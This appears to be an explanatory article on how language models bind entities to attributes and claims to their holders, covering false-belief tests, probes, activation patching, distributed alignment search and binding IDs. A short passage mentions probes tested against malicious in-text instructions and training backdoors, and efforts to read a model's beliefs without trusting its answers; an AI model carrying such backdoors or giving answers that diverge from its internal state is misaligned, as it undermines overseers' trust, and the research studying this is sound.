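# How language models bind entities and attach claims to the agents who hold them

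## The binding problem: keeping each claim with the person who holds it

In the study of minds and neural networks, binding means representing which attributes belong to which entity. In *Feature binding, attention and object perception*, the psychologist Anne Treisman (1998) described the binding problem as how we select and integrate the separate features of objects "in the correct combinations". Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, face the same problem when they process text. Because texts report people's beliefs as well as facts, a model must also keep each claim with its holder, the believer, speaker or source to whom the text attributes it.

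In a short text, Anna thinks a cup is blue, Ben thinks it is red, and it is actually green. There are six ways to assign the three colours to Anna's belief, Ben's belief and the cup itself, and the text would contain the same set of words in each case. A model that stored only that set could therefore only guess which colour Ben believes the cup to be, and it would be right about one time in three.

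Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give a measure of what is missing. They developed it for computer vision, but it carries over. Let F record which features are present, O record which combinations of features are present, and Z be whatever the model has stored. The binding information in Z is the mutual information I(O; Z), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. Some of that reduction comes simply from knowing the features, so Huang and colleagues also define a stricter quantity that discounts it:

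I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

In the cup example, "Ben's belief, red" counts as one combination. If the six arrangements are equally likely, someone who knows all the words still needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information to identify the correct arrangement. The word-set model provides none of this information. A model must encode all of it to answer every question about every arrangement correctly.

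Tagging the words in the set with roles, so that it contains "Ben as thinker" in place of "Ben", is not enough to tell some beliefs apart. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally produces the same tags as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary: John-agent, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, Sally-patient, loving and hating. Finer tags, such as a single feature for "agent who loves Mary", would separate the two beliefs, but the system would then need roughly as many basic features as the language has sentences. It would also have no feature ready for a combination it had never met, and people read new combinations all the time.

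### Where the problem comes from

Psychologists first encountered binding in vision. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system registers features such as colour and shape separately and in parallel, and that focused attention then joins them into objects. When their subjects looked for a blue letter or an S, each extra letter on the card added about 3 milliseconds to the search. When they looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, they had to use both colour and shape to identify the target, and each extra letter added about 60 milliseconds. Without attention, people sometimes join features wrongly. In an example from *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects*, they may report a red X and a yellow Y as a yellow X and a red Y. Treisman and Schmidt's 1982 paper on such errors,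 *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, already lists "voices to speakers" among the things that perception has to allocate.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units. They held that a network could have properly structured representations only by implementing a conventional symbol-processing machine. Paul Smolensky's reply, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), gave a method for binding inside a network. It assigns a vector to each variable and each value, multiplies the two vectors in each pair, and adds the products. The cup text becomes Anna⊗blue + Ben⊗red + fact⊗green. If the vectors for Anna, Ben and fact are perpendicular to one another and have length one, multiplying the sum by Ben's vector returns exactly red.

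Nobody builds this method into today's language models, so researchers have to find out by experiment how the models bind entities. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models often mark an entity and its attribute with the same abstract tag, called a binding ID.

### Three tasks that look alike

Feng and Steinhardt give a minimal example of binding. A text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The model can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand in its weights, the numbers set during training. But it must represent where Bob lives in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, because that fact is true only in this text.

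Entity tracking also requires a model to update bindings as the text changes them. Suppose the cup text continues with Carla painting the cup yellow while Ben is out of the room. A model that still answers "green" when asked for the cup's current colour bound the original colour correctly but failed to update it. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, study updating as a separate mechanism. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives evidence against the idea that a model keeps a running record of every entity's state. In texts about boxes and their contents, the activations of Llama-3.1-70B at the end of the text held no consistent record of what was in all the boxes.

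Attribution means binding a whole claim to its holder without endorsing the claim. When Carla paints the cup, its colour changes but Ben's belief does not, because he did not see her. A model that tracks the cup by replacing each old colour with the new one would therefore get Ben's belief wrong. Binding attributes to entities does not solve this either, because the text has only one cup, which would end up blue, red and green with no way to tell which colour answers which question. The model also needs the frame, the perspective under which a value holds: Anna's belief, Ben's belief, or reality.

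### The false-belief test

Developmental psychologists faced a similar difficulty with children. A child who correctly says where someone will look for a toy may be thinking about that person's belief, or may just be reporting where the toy is. If the belief is true, the answer is the same either way. The false-belief test distinguishes the two by using a case where the person is wrong about where the toy is, so the answers differ.

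The best-known version comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. To give it, the child has to remember both that the marble is in the box and that Sally believes it is in the basket, without letting either overwrite the other.

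Baron-Cohen and colleagues adapted the test from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (their 1983 abstract appears in PsychTable's online entry *Theory of Mind*). None of Wimmer and Perner's 3–4-year-olds answered correctly in both of two stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this. When 4–6-year-olds answered incorrectly, they had forgotten the object's original location in only about 20% of cases. In the rest, they remembered it but did not use it to answer for the absent character.

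In the Sally–Anne story, the right answer is also the first location mentioned, so a language model could pass by repeating that location without tracking anyone's belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a version that prevents this shortcut. A character can see only one of two painters at work, and the order in which the painters act varies independently of which one the character sees. Three models with about 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) failed. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was 87% correct, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the visible painter went first or last, which suggests that it relied on the order of events. Three models with 7 billion parameters, still a fairly modest size, solved this simple form of the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

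### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector at a token and adds the result back in. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Tulu-2-13b, a mid-sized model discussed below, has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Because layers add to the stream, the vector at "red" can carry the word itself, its place in the text, and perhaps something about Ben at the same time.

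Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream at every token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. To update token t, the head compares t's query with the key of each token s by taking their dot product, turns the results into weights w(t, s) that add up to one, and collects the values in those proportions:

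output at t = Σ w(t, s) · value(s), summed over all s up to and including t

A transformer faces the binding problem when it is given the cup text and the question "What does Ben think?" and must produce a colour. Some head at the last token has to put most of its attention weight on a token that holds "red". The words "blue", "red" and "green" are all colours and equally relevant to a question about a cup, so the head can pick out "red" only if information stored at that token, or at one that has already copied from it, connects "red" with Ben.

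The sum stops at t, so no token receives information from a later one. Developers train these models to predict each token from the ones before it, and a model that could read ahead would copy the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) notes that in the sentence "Tim loves tea", the model cannot copy "tea" backwards into the residual stream at "Tim". According to its summary of earlier work, models instead gather the information about a group of bound items at the group's last item, where later tokens can retrieve it. In the cup text, the vector at "Ben" can contain nothing about red. The vector at "red" can contain information about Ben, but not the fact that he is mistaken, because the text has not yet reached "green". If the model marks his belief as false, it does so at "green" or afterwards.

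### Reading activations with probes

Researchers usually look for information in a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from them. A linear probe for colour has one direction in activation space for each colour. It takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and outputs the colour with the highest score, or "none" if no score passes a threshold. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes of this kind for names, countries, occupations and foods in Tulu-2-13b.

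A name probe and a colour probe run on the cup text will detect Anna, Ben, blue, red and green. This is the same word set as before, and it still leaves six possible arrangements. Feng and colleagues addressed this problem using a subspace, a small set of directions within the activation vector that carries one kind of information. In the binding subspace they identified, the vector for "Greg" resembles the vector for "nurse" if the text describes Greg as a nurse, and does not resemble the vector for "physicist". Their method pairs each attribute with the name it most resembles in that subspace to recover whole propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They trained it on simple template sentences, and it also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

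Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, observe that probing experiments are widely used but still hard to design and analyze soundly. A probe can also pick up information in the activations that the model never uses, so much of the work on binding relies on interchange interventions, in which researchers replace part of the activations with those from another text and check whether the answer changes.

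### Whose view does a probe read?

Feng and colleagues also tested their probes where the model's answers were wrong because of a malicious instruction in the text, a backdoor planted in training, or gender bias. In all three settings, the propositions they decoded were closer to the text than the model's answers were. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a model's answers against its internal state, but the test texts state each fact outright, and nobody in them holds a view that the text contradicts. In the cup example, a method that recovers "the cup is red" has found a proposition that the model does represent, but the method is wrong about the cup unless it also attributes the claim to Ben.

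The mechanism that binds attributes to entities might also bind claims to the people who hold them. "Ben thinks red" resembles "Ben has a red hat", and a model that had learned to link "red" with "Ben" could answer correctly in both cases. But the hat is red, while Ben's belief about the cup may be false, so a model that treats the belief as another attribute of Ben still needs some way to keep it out of its account of the cup. *Mechanist* (2026) separates world knowledge from personal belief and attributed belief for this reason, citing evidence that models may fail to tell objective knowledge from the beliefs of individuals.

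Safety researchers have long wanted to learn what a model itself takes to be true without having to trust its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to answer yes–no questions from a model's hidden activations alone, with no human labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that such methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which need not be knowledge. They expect that future unsupervised methods will still have trouble distinguishing what the model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. That character could be a persona the model has adopted, as examined in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), or an imagined human observer, in which case the probe is a human simulator and reports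 what a person would believe. Researchers who knew how a model marks the holder of a claim could use that mark to tell these cases apart.

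## Interchange interventions: how a variable is located inside a network

An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's activations on one text with activations from another. If the model's answer then changes as a hypothesis predicts, the swapped-in part probably carries the information in question. Many researchers call the operation activation patching, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as the standard tool of earlier work on binding.

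### One swap on the cup story

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents whom a question is about. On the cup story, the experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original input: "Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is red, and it is actually green. What colour does Ben think it is?" The model answers "red".
2. Run the model on a counterfactual input, here the same text with a question about Anna, and save the activations. The model answers "blue".
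3. Run the original input again, but overwrite one activation, say the residual stream at the last token after layer 20, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Read the answer.

If the answer is now "blue", the saved vector may have encoded that the question is about Anna, or it may have encoded the word "blue" itself, which the counterfactual run was about to output. A swap at the last token after the final layer always yields the counterfactual answer, because the model computes its next word from that vector alone.

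Changing the colours in the counterfactual text distinguishes these explanations. In the new version, Anna thinks the cup is white, Ben thinks it is black, and it is actually yellow. The question is again about Anna. If the saved vector carries a finished answer, the swap will make the model output "white". If it carries nothing relevant, the model will still output "red". If it carries "Anna is the one being asked about", the later layers will look up Anna's belief in the original text, and the model will output "blue". Neither run produces "blue" without the swap, and the word does not occur in the counterfactual text, so copying cannot explain it.

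In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on two stories. The right answer was coffee in the original story, which also mentioned beer, and tea in the counterfactual one. When they replaced the last token's residual stream in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". Beyond layer 56, the same swap made it answer "tea". At the earlier layers, the last token evidently held something that indicated which drink to fetch, and it held the drink itself only at the later ones.

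### A pair that tests who is being asked about

The answer "blue" still leaves something open. Anna is the first person in both texts, so the vector might carry her name or only "the first holder mentioned". To tell these apart, the researcher needs a third holder and a different order:

- Original: Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is red, Dana thinks it is purple, and it is actually green. The question is about Dana.
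- Counterfactual: Ben thinks the cup is black, Anna thinks it is white, Dana thinks it is orange, and it is actually yellow. The question is about Anna.

Each hypothesis about the swapped vector now predicts a different colour.

| What the vector carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The name of the holder, Anna | blue |
| The holder's place in the order, second | red |
| The finished answer | white |
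| Nothing relevant to the question | purple |

If the model said "green", the swap would have disturbed attribution altogether and left the model reporting the actual colour.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed their pairs this way. In their example, the original answer is "tea", and three hypotheses about how the model retrieves it predict "jam", "ale" and "pie" respectively after the swap. But "pie" was also the answer in the counterfactual run, so these pairs could not show whether the vector held a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. They had to run a separate experiment to find out.

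### Causal abstraction and how to score it

The predictions for a vector that carries a name come from a small algorithm that builds a table of holders and colours, sets a variable Q to the holder named in the question, and returns the colour listed for Q. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a high-level algorithm correctly describes a network.

The researcher first aligns each variable in the algorithm with part of the network's activations, for example Q with the last token's residual stream after layer 20. Then she runs both the algorithm and the network on the original text, with matching changes. In the algorithm, she sets Q to the value it has on the counterfactual input. In the network, she replaces the aligned activations with those from the counterfactual input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal conditions. The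 map from network states to algorithm states must reach every state of the algorithm, and matching interventions must have the same effect.

In practice the match is a matter of degree, which researchers measure with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = pairs on which network and algorithm give the same answer after the swap ÷ all pairs tested

If the algorithm predicts the network's answer on 72 of 80 pairs, the IIA is 90%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that at 100% the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions the researchers performed. They add that such a score is uncommon.

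Even a perfect score does not single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the strategy as "what-then-where", meaning that researchers propose an algorithm and then look for a place in the network that fits it. They can only find algorithms they thought of, and the paper cites earlier work in which many different algorithms fitted the same network. A variable that fits perfectly can also break down into simpler parts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, but the representation broke down into parts that encoded which words were present. Someone who found a perfect match for "who is being asked about" would also have to check whether it was made of something simpler, such as the name.

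### Swapping a subspace

A swap of the whole residual-stream vector moves the queried holder together with everything else at that token. To isolate one variable, researchers swap only a subspace. Let h be the vector from the original run and h_c the vector from the counterfactual run. Let R be a matrix with k orthonormal columns, meaning directions that are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The new vector is

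h' = h + RRᵀ(h_c − h)

Rᵀ measures how much the two vectors differ along each of the k directions, and R turns those k numbers back into a full-length vector to add to h. h' equals h_c along the chosen directions and h along every direction perpendicular to them.

If h = (3, 1) and h_c = (5, 4), a swap along the first axis gives (5, 1), which changes only the first number. A swap along the oblique direction (0.6, 0.8) gives (5.16, 3.88), which changes both. Networks often spread a variable over many numbers this way, so nobody can find R by looking at the numbers one at a time.

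Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that *Finding Alignments* introduced, learns R by gradient descent, the procedure by which developers train networks. For each pair, the researcher works out the algorithm's answer c after the swap. DAS then performs the swap in the network with the current R and adjusts R to make c more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the quantity to minimise as

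L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, h')

where x is the original input and the sum runs over N pairs. Training is cheap. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used about 150 steps and roughly 160 to 240 items. They also had to choose the number of directions k, and tried several values. *Boundless* DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace as well.

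Desiderata-based masking selects directions from a fixed list. Prakash and colleagues saved the activations at a given token for 500 samples and applied singular value decomposition, which produces a set of perpendicular directions that together account for the variation in those activations. They gave each direction a mask value between 0 and 1 and trained the values on 80 pairs to minimise

L = −(score the network gives to the algorithm's answer) + λ Σ m

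where m stands for the mask values. The second term penalises every direction kept, so a larger λ produces a smaller subspace. After training, they rounded each value to 0 or 1 and used the surviving directions as the columns of R in the swap formula. DAS can turn R to any direction at all, including one along which the activations hardly ever vary. Masking can only choose among directions that come from real activations, which makes it less flexible but also gives it fewer ways to go wrong.

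### Why decoding and deletion are not enough

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* shows that a probe can decode information that the subspace controlling the model's answer does not depend on. In layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word identified without error whether the word came from a statement of belief or a statement of fact. But intervening on the answer-controlling subspace at that word changed answers about belief and reality alike.

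A variable can also affect the model's answer to one question but not another. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigns objects to people by colour. Intervening on a subspace trained on the reported colour changed that colour in every test item but never changed which person the model assigned the object to. An IIA is therefore specific to the question tested as well as to the location in the network.

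Ablation deletes information, for example by setting an activation to zero, to test whether the answer gets worse. If the model can no longer say what Ben thinks after a researcher deletes a component, that component might have held Ben's name, the colour red, or just the fact that the sentence is a question. A swap is more informative because the hypothesis has to predict which new answer will appear. Deletion can also miss a component that matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mention earlier findings that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over when a researcher removes a component.

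### Activations that ordinary text never produces

After a subspace swap on the cup story, one part of the vector encodes Anna while the rest still comes from a question about someone else. Ordinary text may never produce that combination, so the network's response to it could be a poor guide to how the network normally works.

Grant and colleagues show how easily an intervention can produce activations unlike the network's natural ones. If the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. They prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods: DAS, a method that reconstructs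 activations from learned features, and the addition of average differences, which Feng and Steinhardt used to study binding. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves.

This is harmless if the unusual part of the vector lies along directions that don't affect the later layers. But it may also activate a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which such a unit alone produced the predicted answer in one test case. The experiment would seem to confirm the hypothesis even though the natural mechanism played no part in the result.

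As a remedy, they add a term to the DAS objective that pulls each altered vector towards the average of natural vectors with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. They acknowledge that this reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a small deviation can still activate a hidden unit. They recommend that researchers report how far their swaps deviate from natural activations and test the swaps in several contexts.

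### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues identified a more specific danger for learned subspaces. They describe a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input x to its output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output here. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect it but is always zero. Suppose we swap along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with input 5, even though h₃ hasn't changed. Because h₁ differs between the two runs, swapping along this direction also changes h₂, which affects the output.

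They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. After a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the right next word is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the order of the two names, then measured what percentage of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names was closed by a swap along that direction. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

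| Swap in GPT-2 Small | Gap closed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the relevant heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the entire MLP had a slight effect that was the opposite of the intended one. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests.

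Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to h₃ in the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. With the ignored part of its direction removed, a swap from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this unit fails the test too. They also point out that GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time, and regard a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. They argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that closes nearly half the gap can matter without flipping the answer alone.

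Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test cannot settle the matter by itself, but their calculation does not explain the result for the whole MLP. Swapping all the hidden units in the three-unit network changes the output to 5, whereas swapping the whole MLP in GPT-2 did not help at all. When swapping along a direction works but swapping the whole component that contains it does not, there is good reason for suspicion. Research on binding is less exposed to this problem because Prakash and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues swap residual-stream vectors. Everything that earlier layers have computed at a token has to pass through that vector, so information cannot bypass the swap at that token.

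### When any network fits any algorithm

The swap formula assumes that a variable lies along straight directions, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The alignment map is the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network fits any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

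One of those assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. The activation then identifies the input, and a powerful enough map can compute "the question is about Anna" from it, even if the network doesn't. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In these models, complicated maps reached an IIA of 100% on the task with Mary and John.

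Both DAS in its usual form and desiderata-based masking allow only linear maps, which blocks this result. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some things non-linearly. Relaxing it can help researchers find more, but makes what they find weaker evidence of how the network works, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how far to relax it. They found that the maps needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training progressed. A perfect fit with a simple map is therefore better evidence of a learned mechanism than a perfect fit alone.

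### Checks on a learned subspace

Even a linear R can fit accidental patterns in its training data. With eight directions in Tulu-2-13b's vectors of 5,120 numbers, R has 40,960 entries, and a few hundred pairs are not much to train them on. Wu and colleagues therefore insist on training with many examples and testing on others. They criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only force one particular answer. Held-out items usually share the training items' sentence templates, though, so success on them shows that R works for new names and colours but is much weaker evidence that it works for new kinds of text.

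An IIA means little until one knows how often a random subspace would succeed in the same set-up. Steele and colleagues found that a swap along one random direction gave the predicted answer in 58.3% of held-out items, because a swap along any direction transferred some information about the colour. One direction learned by DAS reached 88.3%, two reached 96.7%, and four reached 100%. Without the random comparison, a score of 60% here could pass for partial success, whereas in other experiments the random score is zero.

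Projection ablation answers the worry that a subspace matters only when someone interferes with it. The researcher runs the model on a single text, with no activations from elsewhere, and removes the component of h inside the subspace:

h' = h − RRᵀh

*Belief-reality separation* deleted the subspaces that select between belief and reality in OLMo-2-7B. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to zero on questions about belief and from 100% to 2.2% on questions about reality. Deletion also produces unusual activations, but these alone do not explain the drop, because removing eight random directions left the answers nearly unchanged. This is stronger evidence than a high IIA alone that the model normally uses these subspaces, since a dormant direction carries almost nothing on an ordinary run and removing it should make little difference.

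### Items the model gets wrong

Many studies run swaps only on items that the model already answers correctly. This restriction is useful because, if the model answers incorrectly before the swap, the algorithm does not describe that run and the answer after the swap is hard to interpret. Prakash and colleagues used 80 correctly answered samples per experiment and chose models that were more than 80% accurate on their stories.

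The IIA covers only items the model answers correctly, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves when it fails. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was about 92% accurate on stories that state who can see whom, so the selected items represent most of its behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B without instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, was only 43% accurate on the same stories, so even a perfect IIA would describe less than half of what it does. The model might use the same mechanism on the remaining items and make a mistake at one step, or it might use a different mechanism. Swaps on correct items cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

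## Binding IDs: a shared tag for an entity and its attribute

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Feng and Steinhardt used interchange interventions to find out how a model links an entity to its attribute. Most of their experiments use a task called CAPITALS, which varies the names and countries in texts like the one about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model has to complete "Bob lives in the city of". Their main model is LLaMA-30b, which Meta released in 2023.

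Their hypothesis is that the model numbers the pairs and marks both members of pair k with the same tag, the binding ID. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair k, the activations are

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The vectors f_E(e) and f_A(a) represent the words, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the tags. The entity's tag and the attribute's tag may be different vectors, as long as the model can match them by their shared k. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the k attached to "Bob" and retrieves the attribute with that k.

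Under the binding ID hypothesis, the activation at "Thailand" contains nothing about Bob except a tag that the activation at "Bob" also contains. This differs from Smolensky's scheme, in which the tensor product that binds Bob to Thailand depends on both.

### Two predictions

If the activation at a country holds only the country and its tag, it should still work when moved into another text. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Peru. The researcher replaces the activation at "France" in the first text with the one at "Italy". If the new activation carries "Italy" and the tag of the first pair, the model should now place Alice in Rome. If it carries Carol's name instead, the model should not use it to answer a question about Alice.

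The model did give the transplanted country's capital a high probability for the first person, and its answer for the second person stayed the same. When Feng and Steinhardt also transplanted the name, the model linked the new name to the new country. When asked about the old name, whose activation had been replaced, the model spread its probability about evenly over the candidates.

The researchers replaced a token's activations at every layer. For names, they also replaced the activations at the next token, which turned out to carry the tag too. They froze all other activations in the text, so the change could not affect those at later words. The experiments therefore show how already computed activations store the pairs, but not how the model assigns the tags as it processes the text.

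If the hypothesis is right, retrieval should depend on the tags alone, and not on position, as it would if the model paired each name with the next country after it. Researchers can test this in LLaMA models because these models apply a token's position separately in each layer, when attention compares queries with keys, rather than writing it into the residual stream. A researcher can therefore change the position that attention uses for an activation without altering the activation itself.

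Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, then did the same with the countries. If position determined the binding, the swaps would have reversed the answers. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries had a small effect, making a country more probable the later it appeared to be. Because this happened whichever person the question was about, they regard it as a bias and correct for it in their accuracy figures by subtracting the median score for each position in the text. The correction uses no information about who lives where, so it cannot supply the answer.

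### Swapping only the tags

A transplant moves the word and the tag together. To change the tag alone, Feng and Steinhardt needed the difference between two tags. They subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second and averaged over 500 samples, so that the words cancelled out:

Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They obtained Δ_E for names in the same way. Adding Δ_A to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap the countries' tags without changing the words. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against what the text says.

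| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | Names' tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The score only compares the two countries in the text, so a model that had lost the binding would be right half the time. An accuracy near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's country. Swapping both sets of tags restored the accuracy, which is even harder to explain as damage, because two kinds of damage would not normally cancel. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00.

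### A worked example

Suppose each activation has four numbers, with the first two encoding the word and the last two encoding the tag. For simplicity, let each name and its country share a tag vector, (1, 1) for the first name-country pair and (3, 2) for the second.

| Token | Word | Tag | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (5, 0, 1, 1) |
| France | (4, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 1, 1) |
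| Bob | (0, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 2) | (0, 5, 3, 2) |
| Thailand | (−4, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 2) | (−4, 4, 3, 2) |

Suppose also that the model weighs each country by exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the country's tag and the person's tag, and scales the weights to add up to one. For Alice, d² is 0 for France and 2² + 1² = 5 for Thailand. France gets a weight of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99%, and the model answers "Paris".

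The difference between the tags is (2, 1). Adding it to Alice's tag gives (3, 2), and subtracting it from Bob's gives (1, 1). Alice's tag now matches Thailand's, and the model answers "Bangkok". If we swap the countries' tags too, France's tag becomes (3, 2) and matches Alice's again.

Adding (2, 1) to the first two numbers instead would leave the distances between tags unchanged. Adding a random vector in a real model has much the same effect, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a random direction has almost no component in the few that carry tags.

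### Tags between and beyond the observed ones

The model might have a fixed set of tags, or any point in some region of activation space might serve as one. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-13b a text with two entity-attribute pairs and replaced the second pair's tags with the first pair's. Accuracy fell to chance. They then added new tags, made by combining, in varying proportions, the differences between tags from texts with three pairs, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

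The model matched entities to their attributes whenever the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. This held for tags between the observed ones and for tags well outside them, including mixtures with negative proportions. When the tags were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%.

The worked example behaves the same way. If Bob and Thailand have the tag (2, 1.5), halfway between the two original tags, d² is 1.25 and the right country gets 78% of the weight. With (1.2, 1.1), very close to the tag of Alice and France, it gets 51%. With (−1, 0), on the far side of that tag, it gets 99% again. This suggests that a model can confuse two people because their tags are too similar, without losing either's name or attribute.

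### Transfer to other tasks

If the model uses one set of tags for binding in general, tags from one task should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between tags in texts from the CAPITALS task with three entity-attribute pairs, then added differences measured in other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|
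| CAPITALS itself | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL: all the names, then all the countries | 0.87 |
| FRUITS: the food each person likes | 0.80 |
| SHAPES: the colour of each shape | 0.71 |
| BIOS: a short biography of each person | 0.47 |
| None (zero vector) | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The PARALLEL results show that the tags don't depend on the name and country being in the same clause. In SHAPES, which has no people, the tags still recover most of the lost accuracy. The result for BIOS may be weak because its attributes are about a sentence long, so no single token holds the whole attribute.

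Swapping tags also changes the model's answers when a question requires a further reasoning step. One variant adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b was right 73% of the time about the first person and 79% about the second. Swapping one set of tags reduced these scores to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both sets brought them back to 71% and 77%. The drop matches what a complete exchange of the two people would produce, since a model that is right about three times in four would then be right about one time in four.

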